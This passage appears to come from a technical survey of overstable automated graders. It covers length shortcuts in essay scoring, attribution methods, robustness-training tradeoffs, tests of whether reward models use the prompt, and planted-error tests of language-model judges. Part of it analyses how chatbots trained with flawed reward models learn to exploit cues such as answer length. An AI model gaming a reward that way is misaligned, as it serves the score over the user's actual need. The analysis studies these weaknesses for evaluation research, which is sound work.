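| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 1.31 |
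| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The weights in the last row are also the best for a scorer without access to length. That scorer responds to the loss of content three times as strongly as the one in the first row, but a developer who compared them on ordinary essays would choose the first-row scorer because its scores agree better with human scores.

In the third row, the model measures content more accurately. If it could measure content perfectly, it would give length no weight. In this example, length displaces content only because content is harder to measure.

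*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) is about software that picks algorithms, but its formal definition of shortcut learning fits the example. It divides a model's input into a core part and a spurious part, and defines shortcut learning as relying on the spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but in later use it does not. In the example, the core part is measured content and the spurious part is length, which adds information in training only because the measure of content is noisy. When a tester damages an essay's content and keeps its length fixed, length carries no information about the damage.

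### Do graders really rely on length?

In real essays, length and grades are correlated, though less closely than in the first row of the table. *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* (Jeon and Strube, 2021) found an average correlation of 0.70 on the ASAP questions and 0.59 on essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. These figures don't show whether raters reward length itself or whether longer essays say more.

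Jeon and Strube then changed how a simple neural grader handles length. The grader produces a list of numbers for each word and averages these lists over the essay. Dividing by the essay's own length removes much of the information about how long it is. They divided by the average length of all essays on the same question instead, so shorter essays produced smaller totals. On the ASAP data, this raised the grader's average QWK from 0.736 to 0.766, about the same as SkipFlow's 0.764. On TOEFL, it made no useful difference, with 64.2% of grades correct before the change and 64.0% after.

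Jeon and Strube suggest that earlier neural graders may owe some of their success on ASAP to the link between length and grades, but their results by question make this less clear. About 70% of the average gain came from a single question, where QWK rose from 0.536 to 0.706, and length and grades were least closely related on that question. The change also made almost no difference to a grader built on XLNet, a pretrained language model. Information about length may not have been useful to that grader, or the grader may already have been able to infer it.

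A more direct test compares how closely a grader's scores and human scores each follow length. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, say that a grader has a shortcut when

$$\rho(\hat{y}, z) \gg \rho(y, z),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the grader's score, $y$ is the human score, $z$ is a feature such as word count, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. They trained two graders on recordings of people learning English. One used ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to read transcripts, and the other used a speech model, wav2vec 2.0, to process the audio.

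Human scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the number of words and 0.45 with speaking time. Scores from both automated graders correlated more strongly with such exploitable features than the human scores did. Adding a penalty for this correlation to the training loss moved it back towards the human level.

The worked example predicts the same pattern. In its first row, the scorer's output correlates 0.98 with length, compared with 0.90 for the human score. In general, the scorer's correlation with length is $\rho/R$, where $R$ is its correlation with human scores. Since $R$ is below 1 for any imperfect scorer, we should expect some excess over the human correlation even when the scorer uses content fairly well. The excess is evidence of reliance on length, but it doesn't show how far a score would fall if the speaker said something worse in the same number of words.

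Length was a problem for older graders too. According to Gao and colleagues, an early version of e-rater gave scores close to those predicted from essay length alone. Its developers deliberately reduced this dependence in the second version.

Language models that grade from instructions, without training on graded essays, don't always show the same reliance on length. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) compares small models of this kind with a formula that turns length directly into a grade. The formula agreed with human grades better than any of the models did, with an average QWK of 0.523. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and method, the models' grades fell relative to human grades as essays got longer, so the models apparently gave length less credit than people did.

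Scores can also correlate strongly with length when the scoring model does not reward length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six language-model judges gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, and each judge's median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74. But the answers came from two language models, one of which wrote about 520 characters and the other about 230. The two models' average scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 and 0.868.

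The paper's explanation is that answers meeting more of the criteria tend to be both longer and better. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a reward for length could have offset weaker content in the longer answers. An experiment that changes only length avoids this problem. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), a language-model judge gave companies' climate disclosures similar scores before and after they were lengthened with no change in content.

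### What attribution reveals inside essay graders

Attribution methods divide a score among the parts of the input. Singla and colleagues used integrated gradients, which compares an essay with a baseline, in this case an empty input made up of zeros. One moves from the baseline to the essay in many small steps and measures, at each step, how sensitive the score is to each number in the input. The attribution of a number is the amount by which it changed along the way, multiplied by the average sensitivity:

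$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,b) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(b + \alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the grader's score, $x$ is the essay as numbers, $b$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the essay. Several numbers represent each word, and their attributions add up to the word's share of the score. The shares of all the words add up to the difference between the essay's score and the baseline's.

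For the linear scorer in the worked example, an attribution is a weight times a value. With an average essay as the baseline, an essay 2 standard deviations above average on both measured content and length has attributions of 0.32 for content and 1.51 for length. In this simple case, the method correctly identifies length as the cue that matters more.

The graders that Singla and colleagues examined distributed credit in odd ways. In an essay about censorship in libraries, SkipFlow gave no credit to any word after the first 30% of the text. Memory-Nets spread credit over the whole essay, but gave more to words such as "to", "of" and "are" than to "shelves" or "libraries". The BERT grader gave most of its credit to the markers that show where a text begins and ends. When the researchers added the sentence "the world is flat" to the start of an essay, the graders gave it positive credit.

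Singla and colleagues conclude that the graders behave like bag-of-words models, which use the words in an essay but not their order. When they shuffled an essay's sentences, the attributions changed by less than 0.002%, and the scores also changed little. The attribution result is hard to reconcile with their SkipFlow finding. If SkipFlow credits only the first 30% of an essay, shuffling should bring new sentences into that part and change which words get credit. The essay on censorship may have been unusual, or the graders may differ in ways the reported figure doesn't show.

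Bag-of-words behaviour would also explain only some kinds of overstability. A bag-of-words grader can't distinguish "The dam helped the farmers" from "The farmers helped the dam", because both contain the same words. But it can respond when "ruined" replaces "helped", unless the two words contribute about the same amount to the score. The bag-of-words account also doesn't fit the 2025 DeBERTa grader, which did respond to scrambled words.

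Singla and colleagues also found signs that graders learn which words go with which grades. Some of the words that changed scores most sharply were rare in the training essays and appeared with only a few grades. On one question marked from 0 to 3, "homesickness" was associated with a 3 and the misspelling "conclution" with a 0. In BABEL essays, the graders gave negative credit to the obscure words "forbearance" and "legerdemain" and positive credit to ordinary words such as "celebration". This is evidence against the idea that obscure words were the reason these nonsense essays got high marks.

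One reason to be careful with attributions is that they can't show whether a grader treats words separately or together. Suppose a score is the product of two inputs, $F = x_1x_2$, and both go from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the essay. Integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each input, as it would for a scorer that adds half a point for each. Yet removing one input would lower the first score from 1 to 0 and the second only from 1 to 0.5.

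The credit that BERT's markers receive is ambiguous for a similar reason. The markers are the same in every essay, so they can't by themselves explain why one essay scores higher than another. But BERT combines each token with all the others, so the credit may partly reflect the words around the markers.

The effect of length is also hard to detect with integrated gradients. As Gao and colleagues point out, a grader like ModernBERT never receives the word count as an input. It can pick up length indirectly, from the number and positions of the tokens. Integrated gradients would have to divide any effect of length among the individual words, so it could be mistaken for the effect of the words themselves.

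The choice of baseline can also change the attributions. Singla and colleagues chose an empty essay because they expected the rubric to give it a 0, but the scales for two of the eight ASAP questions start above 0. An average essay would be another reasonable baseline. Attribution can suggest which cues to test, but to find out whether a grader ignores a claim, researchers still have to change the claim and score the essay again.

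### Why the training loss leaves information unused

In the worked example, the model's measure of content was too noisy to be very useful. A model can also fail to use information that it has extracted accurately, as Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) showed with image classifiers.

Most networks discard information about an image as they process it, which makes it difficult to see what they ignore. Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can be run backwards to recover the original image. The network uses 1,000 of these numbers, $z_s$, as scores for 1,000 image classes. The rest, $z_n$, do not affect its classification. Its error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 29.5%, similar to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a standard network.

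The researchers could then swap the content of two images in three steps:

1. Run the network on image A and keep its class scores.
2. Run it on image B and keep the numbers that the classifier doesn't use.
3. Join the two sets and run the network backwards:

$$x^* = F^{-1}\big(z_s^{A},\, z_n^{B}\big).$$

The new image looks like B, but the network gives it exactly the same class probabilities as A. Any network that reduces an image to 1,000 numbers may give some different images the same output, but this result is striking because people see a different object. A search found similar images for ResNet-152, an ordinary network, so the problem isn't limited to invertible networks. Jacobsen and colleagues also trained a second classifier on the unused numbers alone, and it did even better than the original classifier. The network had therefore preserved plenty of information about the class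 without using it.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace this to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For one image, cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is close to zero once $p$ is close to 1, whichever clue the network used to get there. They express the point in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

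$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s).$$

The left side is all the information the image $x$ contains about its label $y$. The first term on the right is the information in the class scores, and the second is what the unused numbers would add. Training increases the first term. If the class scores already predict every training label, the unused numbers add no information on the training images, even if they contain another complete set of clues. The network then has no protection if the clue it relies on disappears.

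To demonstrate this, the researchers planted clues in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single added pixel revealed the digit. In another, each digit had its own type of background texture. At test time, they removed the pixel or assigned textures at random.

| Network and training loss | Error with pixel clue | Error without it | Error with texture clue | Error with random textures |
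|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 0.0% | 57.1% | 0.2% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, altered loss | 0.0% | 34.7% | 0.5% | 60.0% |

Guessing among ten digits gives an error rate of about 90%, so the ResNet had learned almost nothing about the shapes of the digits in the texture version. The planted pixel is like length in the worked example when $\rho = 1$, where the formula for $w_m$ gives content a weight of 0.

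The altered loss in the last row makes the network compete with a second classifier:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\Big[-\sum_i y_i \log p_i(z_s) + \sum_i y_i \log q_i(z_n)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the parameters of the main network and the second classifier, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities they assign to class $i$. The second classifier learns to predict the label from the unused numbers. The main network learns to classify correctly while making the second classifier fail, which forces it to move information about the class into the class scores. After this training, swapping the unused numbers changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

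For the same invertible network, the altered loss cut the error rate by 22 percentage points on the pixel task and 14 on the texture task. The larger improvements that Jacobsen and colleagues report, of up to 38 points, are relative to the ResNet. They also prove that the altered loss preserves all the information about the class if the unused numbers lose all of their information about it and the change in the data meets certain conditions. An error rate of 34.7% suggests that the trained network fell well short of this ideal.

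Essay graders usually minimise squared error rather than cross-entropy, but both losses depend only on the model's output, not on how the model reached it. Singla and colleagues mention research showing that BERT's internal representations encode parts of speech and other grammatical information, yet their BERT grader barely reacted to scrambled sentences. This is consistent with a grader holding relevant information without using it, but their experiment doesn't establish that, because they didn't check whether the trained grader still contained information about word order.

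### How robustness training can erase differences that matter

Robustness training teaches a classifier to keep its answer when an input changes slightly. The developer chooses a way to measure distance and a limit $\varepsilon$, and then minimises the error on the worst change within that limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta) \neq y\}\Big].$$

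Here $\Delta$ is the change to input $x$, $f$ is the classifier and $y$ is the original label. Using the original label for every changed input makes sense only if all changes within the limit are neutral.

The dam example shows why this can go wrong. The misspelled answer differs from the original by two words, and the reversed answer by only one. A grader trained to ignore any change of up to two words would correctly ignore the misspellings, but it would also ignore "ruined". If the limit were one word, the grader would no longer ignore both misspellings together, but it would still ignore the reversal.

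In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define a distance as aligned with human judgement if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. Without this alignment, some material changes are smaller than some neutral ones. If a model is trained to ignore changes up to a size limit, a limit below the smallest material change leaves it free to overreact to larger neutral changes, and a higher limit makes it overstable. The researchers prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify an input by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example.

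To test this, they edited MNIST digits to look like other digits and asked 40 people to label the results. One method changed about 26 pixels per image. Another could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then checked how often different models agreed with the new labels on the images that people had relabelled.

| Edit | People gave a new label | Ordinary model agreed with people | Five robust models agreed with people |
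|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels changed | 55% | 80% | 27–58% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8–27% |

Models trained to resist larger changes did worse on these edits. An earlier version of the experiment, by Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), supported this less consistently. For the edits that changed a few pixels, their ordinary model agreed with people on 54% of the images, while one of the robust models agreed on 58%.

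A model with a mathematical guarantee of robustness can still ignore changes in content. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model proven to keep the correct original label on at least 87% of test images under any pixel changes of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically edited images, the model returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was sound, but it relied on the assumption that changes of this size never alter the correct label.

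Such models still do well on ordinary test images, and Tramèr and colleagues explain why with a simple example. In a slightly simplified version, each input has two cues. The first defines the correct label and is either −0.5 or +0.5. The second is either −1 or +1 and matches the label in, say, 95% of the collected data. An attacker who can change each cue by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first but not the second. Robustness training therefore leads the model to rely on the second cue, and the model is still right 95% of the time on ordinary test data.

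In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a cue of this kind. It predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, and small changes to the image barely affect it, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Essay length is similar, since it predicts grades and hardly changes when someone replaces a word. Training a grader to ignore word replacements could therefore increase its reliance on length, though these image experiments don't test that.

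Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same conflict in text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with similar ones, on textual inference (MNLI) and on recognising duplicate questions. They then searched for synonym replacements that changed a model's answer and for antonym replacements that did not. For example, BERT still classified two questions as duplicates after "difference" became "sameness" in one of them.

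| Model and task | Synonym failures, ordinary training | Synonym failures, SAFER | Antonym failures, ordinary training | Antonym failures, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, inference | 36.6% | 10.6% | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, inference | 30.9% | 10.0% | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| BERT, duplicates | 21.2% | 4.8% | 44.9% | 50.1% |
| RoBERTa, duplicates | 18.9% | 4.9% | 40.5% | 46.1% |

In all four cases, SAFER made the models less sensitive to synonyms and more overstable on antonyms. Some antonym replacements leave the correct answer unchanged, so the failure rates are probably somewhat too high, but this affects both ordinary training and SAFER. SAFER may contribute to the problem by choosing replacements with similar numerical representations, which antonyms can have because people use them in similar contexts. The training may therefore have treated some changes of meaning as neutral.

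The size of the conflict depends on the edit and the training method. When Chen, Ji and Evans added or removed negations instead of using antonyms, they found a conflict on duplicate questions but no significant one on inference. On the inference task, another form of robustness training, A2T, reduced synonym failures without much effect on antonym failures. For BERT on duplicate questions, A2T reduced both, with antonym failures falling from 44.9% to 36.3%. Making a model more robust to neutral edits therefore doesn't always make it less sensitive to material ones.

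## Do reward models use the question when they score an answer?

A reward model receives a prompt and an answer, but its training may do little to make it compare them. If people could pick the better answer in most training pairs without seeing the prompt, a reward model can learn to do the same. Tests suggest that trained reward models do use the prompt, since their scores usually fall sharply when a tester pairs an answer with the wrong prompt. On math problems, however, removing the question changes their choices surprisingly little.

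### What training on pairs requires

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, gives the loss for one pair as

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^w$ the preferred answer, $y^l$ the rejected one, and $r$ the reward. The predicted probability that the preferred answer wins is 50% when the two rewards are equal, 88% when its reward is higher by 2, and 98% when it is higher by 4.

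To see what this loss demands, split the reward into three parts:

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + g(y) + m(x,y).$$

The first part depends only on the prompt, the second only on the answer, and the third on how well the two fit together. The difference between the two rewards is then

$$g(y^w) - g(y^l) + m(x,y^w) - m(x,y^l).$$

The prompt-only term $c(x)$ has cancelled, so a model could score all answers to cooking questions three points higher, and leave its scores for answers to tax questions as they are, without changing the loss.

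Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show that the cancelled term also has no effect on choosing the best answer to a single prompt, but it matters when a developer pools answers to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. On a collection where human helpfulness ratings showed almost no variation between prompts, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in scores from six reward models.

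The cancellation doesn't make a reward model overstable, because $c(x)$ carries no information about whether an answer fits its prompt. The model needs $m$ to judge this fit, and whether it learns $m$ depends on the training pairs. Suppose one prompt asks how many pens are in 3 boxes of 12 and another asks about 4 boxes. Both prompts come with the answers "36 pens" and "48 pens", and people prefer 36 for the first and 48 for the second. No $g$ can satisfy both preferences, and $c$ can't help because it cancels. Without $m$, the best the model can do is give both answers the same reward, which leaves a loss of 0.69 on each pair.

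Ordinary preference data rarely contain the same two answers with the preference reversed. The preferred answer is often clearer or more complete, and usually longer, so $g$ alone may be enough to separate the pair. Once the difference in rewards reaches 4, the loss is only 0.018. Using the prompt as well can then barely reduce the loss, just as using more of the input could barely reduce it for the image classifiers that Jacobsen and colleagues studied.

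Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, argue that existing reward models have this weakness. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training a chatbot with a reward model.) They divide the reward into a "prompt-free" part, which depends only on the answer, and a "prompt-related" part. These correspond roughly to $g$ and $m$. They note that the gap between preferred and rejected answers can grow during training merely because the model gets better at telling the answers apart. They expect such a model to fail on combinations of prompt and answer unlike those in its training data.

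A large prompt-free part can be reasonable, since bad arithmetic deserves a lower reward whatever the question was. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) divides information differently, by whether it is relevant to human preferences. Correct arithmetic and answer length are both prompt-free, but length is often irrelevant to those preferences. A reward model fails when the prompt-related part is too small to lower the reward of a polished answer to the wrong question.

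### Removing the question from mathematics problems

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran partial-input tests on four reward models for mathematics. Two were Skywork-o1 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One Llama model was an outcome reward model, which gives a whole solution one score. The other three models were process reward models, which score every step, and the researchers used the last step's score.

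Xu and colleagues describe reward models that learn from solutions labeled correct or incorrect, rather than from pairs of preferred and rejected solutions. The part of the score that depends only on the question doesn't cancel out in this training, as it does when two solutions to the same question are compared. It can even help predict correctness, since solutions to hard questions are less likely to be correct. But the model can still ignore whether a solution fits the question if the solution alone reveals most errors.

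The problems came from five collections: GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench, GaoKao-2023-En and Minerva Math. Each main experiment used two or four of them. In the first, a language model wrote 32 solutions to each question, and the smaller Skywork model scored them before and after one of these edits:

- **Removal:** delete the question.
- **Shuffling:** pair the solution with a different question.
- **Renumbering:** replace the numbers in the question with random ones.
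- **Truncation:** delete the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

The researchers measured the absolute change in score. Removing the question generally changed scores less than truncating the solution did, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Among the edits to the question, removing it changed scores least, shuffling it changed them moderately, and renumbering it changed them most, especially on GSM8K.

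Absolute changes don't show whether the scores moved in the right direction. Changing the numbers in a question is a material edit for most correct solutions, because they no longer answer it, but a neutral one for most incorrect solutions, which remain wrong. The effect should therefore be largest where most solutions start out correct. That may explain the result on GSM8K, the easiest of the collections. A larger solver in the same study got 95.7% of the answers right on GSM8K, compared with 41.2% on OlympiadBench.

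Xu and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of several solutions. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters generated the solutions for the Skywork rows, and a much weaker Llama model with 1 billion parameters generated those for the other rows.

| Reward model | Solutions per question | No selection | With the question | Question removed | Wrong question |
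|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.5% |
| Llama, outcome | 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama, process | 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

(The paper prints 64.7% for the larger Skywork model with the wrong question, but its four results average 64.5%.)

In the first row, removing the question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, but selection had added only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose. On MATH500 alone, removing the question raised accuracy from 85.4% to 86.0%. The researchers give no confidence intervals, and differences this small could be due to chance.

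The Llama rows are more informative because selection improved accuracy much more in them. Removing the question lowered the outcome model's accuracy by 3 points, or about 29% of its gain from selection. Deleting half of each solution lowered accuracy about as much, to 32.2% without the first half and 32.6% without the second. Across all four rows, selection without the question kept between 71% and 94% of the gain.

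### A worked solution usually reveals its question

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models "prioritize structural consistency over causal correctness", and that they rely on familiar patterns of reasoning instead of understanding the problem. There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. Take this solution:

"Four boxes of 12 pens make 48 pens. Nia gives away 15, so she has 33 left."

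Anyone can work out roughly what the question was from the solution and check the arithmetic. If the solution had said that four boxes make 46 pens, a reader would know it was wrong without seeing the question. The reader would miss only errors that depend on the missing text, such as using four boxes when the question said five. A careful human marker might give most solutions the same score with or without the question, because the deleted information is still in the solution, just as an essay that states its thesis twice still contains it after one statement is deleted.

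This explanation also accounts for the other results. A final answer of 33 reveals almost nothing about the question, so deleting the steps should have a large effect. Changing the numbers in the question makes it contradict the solution, so this should have a larger effect than removing the question. If the reward models checked only whether a solution was internally coherent, changing the numbers in the question would have made no difference.

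The results with the wrong question support the same conclusion. When the question is wrong, almost none of the solutions answers it, so a good scorer should not prefer one to another. The accuracy of its choices, judged against the original question, should therefore drop to about the level of no selection. This happened for three of the four reward models. Correct scoring would produce this drop, though Xu and colleagues present it as a loss of performance. The smaller Skywork model kept about half its gain over no selection, which suggests that it still favoured solutions that looked good regardless of the question, but the difference is only a point.

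None of this proves that the models understand the questions. Renumbering could change a model's score just because a number in the question no longer appears in the solution. A stricter test would change "gives away 15 pens" to "receives 15 pens", which reverses the calculation but keeps every number. Xu and colleagues didn't try such edits. They also didn't ask people to mark the solutions without the questions, so there is no human score to show how much the reward should have changed.

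### Scoring an answer with the wrong prompt

Answers to everyday requests often reveal less about the prompt than a worked solution does. For example, "Yes, but only on weekdays" could answer many different questions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested reward models on such requests by keeping each answer fixed and replacing its prompt. Their main test used 519 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of two answers to each prompt.

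They scored each answer with its original prompt, with four random prompts from the collection, and with three related prompts that asked for something else. They also used a generic instruction, such as "Please respond," and three paraphrases of the original prompt, which are neutral edits. The first three columns of results below are in standard deviations of the original scores.

| Reward model | Fall with random prompts | Fall with related prompts | Average change with paraphrases | Link to human ratings, original prompt | Link to human ratings, generic instruction |
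|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 3.16 | 2.16 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 3.60 | 2.55 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Tulu 3 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| ArmoRM | 3.65 | 1.90 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| URM | 3.25 | 2.16 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| DPA | 3.37 | 1.77 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

All six models responded far more to a wrong prompt than to a paraphrase. The original prompt gave a higher score than all four random prompts for 88% to 99% of the answers, compared with 20% expected by chance. When the researchers replaced every answer with the same stock reply, the original prompt gave the highest score about 20% of the time. The original prompts had no general advantage, so the models must have been responding to the fit between prompt and answer.

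Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also statistically separated the effects of the prompt, the answer and the match between them. The match had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the answer alone. This overstates how much the match matters in normal use, because pairing an answer with a random prompt makes the answer completely irrelevant. When a developer compares several on-topic answers, the match varies much less, and qualities that don't depend on the prompt could still decide the ranking.

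The last two columns of the table address this concern by showing how many standard deviations higher a reward is when the answer's human rating is one standard deviation higher, with the rating of the other answer to the same prompt held fixed. Replacing the prompt with a generic instruction weakened this link in every model. On the original HelpSteer collection, which has four rated answers per prompt, the values ranged from 0.39 to 0.59 with the prompt and from −0.16 to 0.20 with the generic instruction. Without the prompt, these models lost most or all of their ability to identify the answers people found helpful.

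This contrasts with the mathematics results and fits the idea that a worked solution reveals its question. But the comparison isn't exact, because "Please respond" replaces the instruction instead of removing it. The researchers note that this may produce inputs unlike those the models saw in training.

Tulu 3 relied on the prompt less than the other reward models did. Its scores fell by about one standard deviation with random prompts, and on HelpSteer2 the link between its scores and human ratings barely weakened with the generic instruction.

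Scores from six models also fell less when the new prompt was closer to the original. When the new prompt asked for only part of what the original did, scores fell by 0.70 to 1.29 standard deviations. A smaller fall is reasonable here because an answer to the full question also answers the part. The researchers didn't collect new human ratings for the altered pairs, so they can't say whether these falls were large enough.

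A formatting mistake can make a reward model look as if it ignores the prompt. Most of these models expect a special marker at the end of the answer. Without it, the drop in scores with random prompts shrank from 3.16 standard deviations to 0.51 for Skywork V2 and from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM. The likely reason, according to Nikulkov, is that standard training uses only the model's output at the last token and leaves its outputs elsewhere close to noise. When he read scores from the middle of the answers, standard reward models picked the better answer only 48% to 60% of the time.

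Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models to compare the Bradley–Terry loss with regression, which trains the reward to match each answer's human rating, so the prompt-only term doesn't cancel. At 1.7 billion parameters, random prompts lowered scores by an average of 2.00 standard deviations after Bradley–Terry training and 2.75 after regression.

The Bradley–Terry models therefore learned to use the prompt even though their loss doesn't require it. Their smaller fall may be partly due to measuring it in standard deviations. Bradley–Terry training doesn't constrain the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, and variation in that part makes the standard deviation larger. The training settings also contributed, since regression with the Bradley–Terry settings gave a fall of 2.40.

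### What happens when the reward model trains a chatbot

To train a chatbot with a reward model, a developer has the chatbot write answers, scores them and adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the chatbot being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original version. The second term penalises the chatbot for moving too far from the original, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Nothing in the objective refers to correctness except through $r$.

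One popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes it as a simpler alternative to methods that train a separate model to predict rewards. Standard GRPO gives answer $i$ the "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

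Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the mean cancels the prompt-only term again.

Suppose a chatbot writes four answers to the question about Nia's pens. Two are correct, and two misread the number of boxes. Each kind has one short answer and one long one. An overstable reward model misses the misreading and gives both short answers 3.0 and both long ones 3.2:

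| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 3.0 | −1 |
| Correct, long | 3.2 | +1 |
| Misread, short | 3.0 | −1 |
| Misread, long | 3.2 | +1 |

Only the difference in length affects training, even though the answers also differ in correctness. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If the long answers had scored only 0.002 more, the advantages would still be about −1 and +1. If all four rewards had been identical, the advantages would all be zero and the chatbot would learn nothing from the question.

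Overstable reward models often respond slightly to content, and even a slight response can help. If correct answers scored 0.05 more in this example, their average advantage would be about 0.5 higher than that of incorrect answers. But the average advantage of long answers would be about 1.9 higher than that of short ones, so training would favour length about four times as strongly as correctness.

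These calculations follow from the formulas, but they don't establish how often real training goes this way. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which rewards correlated strongly with length and chatbots wrote longer answers after training. This shows that chatbots can learn to exploit a cue such as length, but not that the reward models were insensitive to correctness, since a reward model that responds to both length and correctness could also lead chatbots to write longer answers.

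The most direct evidence on whether reward models use the question comes from using them to select answers, not to train chatbots. In the Llama experiment, the outcome model chose correct solutions 3 percentage points less often when it couldn't see the question. Xu and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with such scores, but one trained that way would probably learn less about reading questions carefully.

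Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the prompt-only term in a small training experiment. They selected one set of training data by raw reward and another by reward minus each prompt's average, then trained a chatbot on each set. The two sets overlapped by 30%, yet neither of the two language-model judges preferred one chatbot to the other. Both chatbots won 50% to 51% of comparisons with the version before training, so the training had hardly any measurable effect. The researchers conclude that the experiment shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

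A developer could measure the effect of ignoring the question by training two chatbots with the same reward model, hiding the question from the reward model for one of them, and comparing how often each chatbot answers correctly. The reward model would first need some training on inputs without questions, so that any difference wasn't due to the unfamiliar format.

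## Do language-model judges notice when a text or a rubric is changed?

Testers of a language-model judge can edit the criterion as well as the answer, and can check whether the score fits the judge's explanation. Older and smaller judges often kept their verdicts after significant edits, although some published failure rates include cases where the edit gave the judge no reason to change its verdict. Several newer judges catch most planted errors, but some also react strongly to changes that should not matter, such as a different tone.

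### Errors planted in good answers

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a test called FBI. GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers to 500 prompts and then made altered copies, each with one of 22 kinds of error. The errors included misspellings, wrong facts (such as "London" in place of "Poland"), bad arithmetic (such as 2 + 3 = 6) and leaving out part of what the user had asked for. Students checked that each of the 1,884 errors deserved a lower mark. The researchers also collected 516 neutral edits, many of them paraphrases.

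The table gives the share of answers whose score stayed the same after the edit. The judges had to give a score and an explanation, without a rubric or a correct answer to compare with.

| Edit | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing errors | 57% | 61% | 74% | 86% |
| Factual errors | 54% | 73% | 84% | 95% |
| Instructions not followed | 57% | 54% | 75% | 90% |
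| Reasoning errors | 25% | 41% | 47% | 71% |
| Neutral edits | 71% | 71% | Not tested | 75% |

Newer models have superseded all four judges, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. (The researchers tested a fifth, Prometheus 2, only with a correct answer to compare with.)

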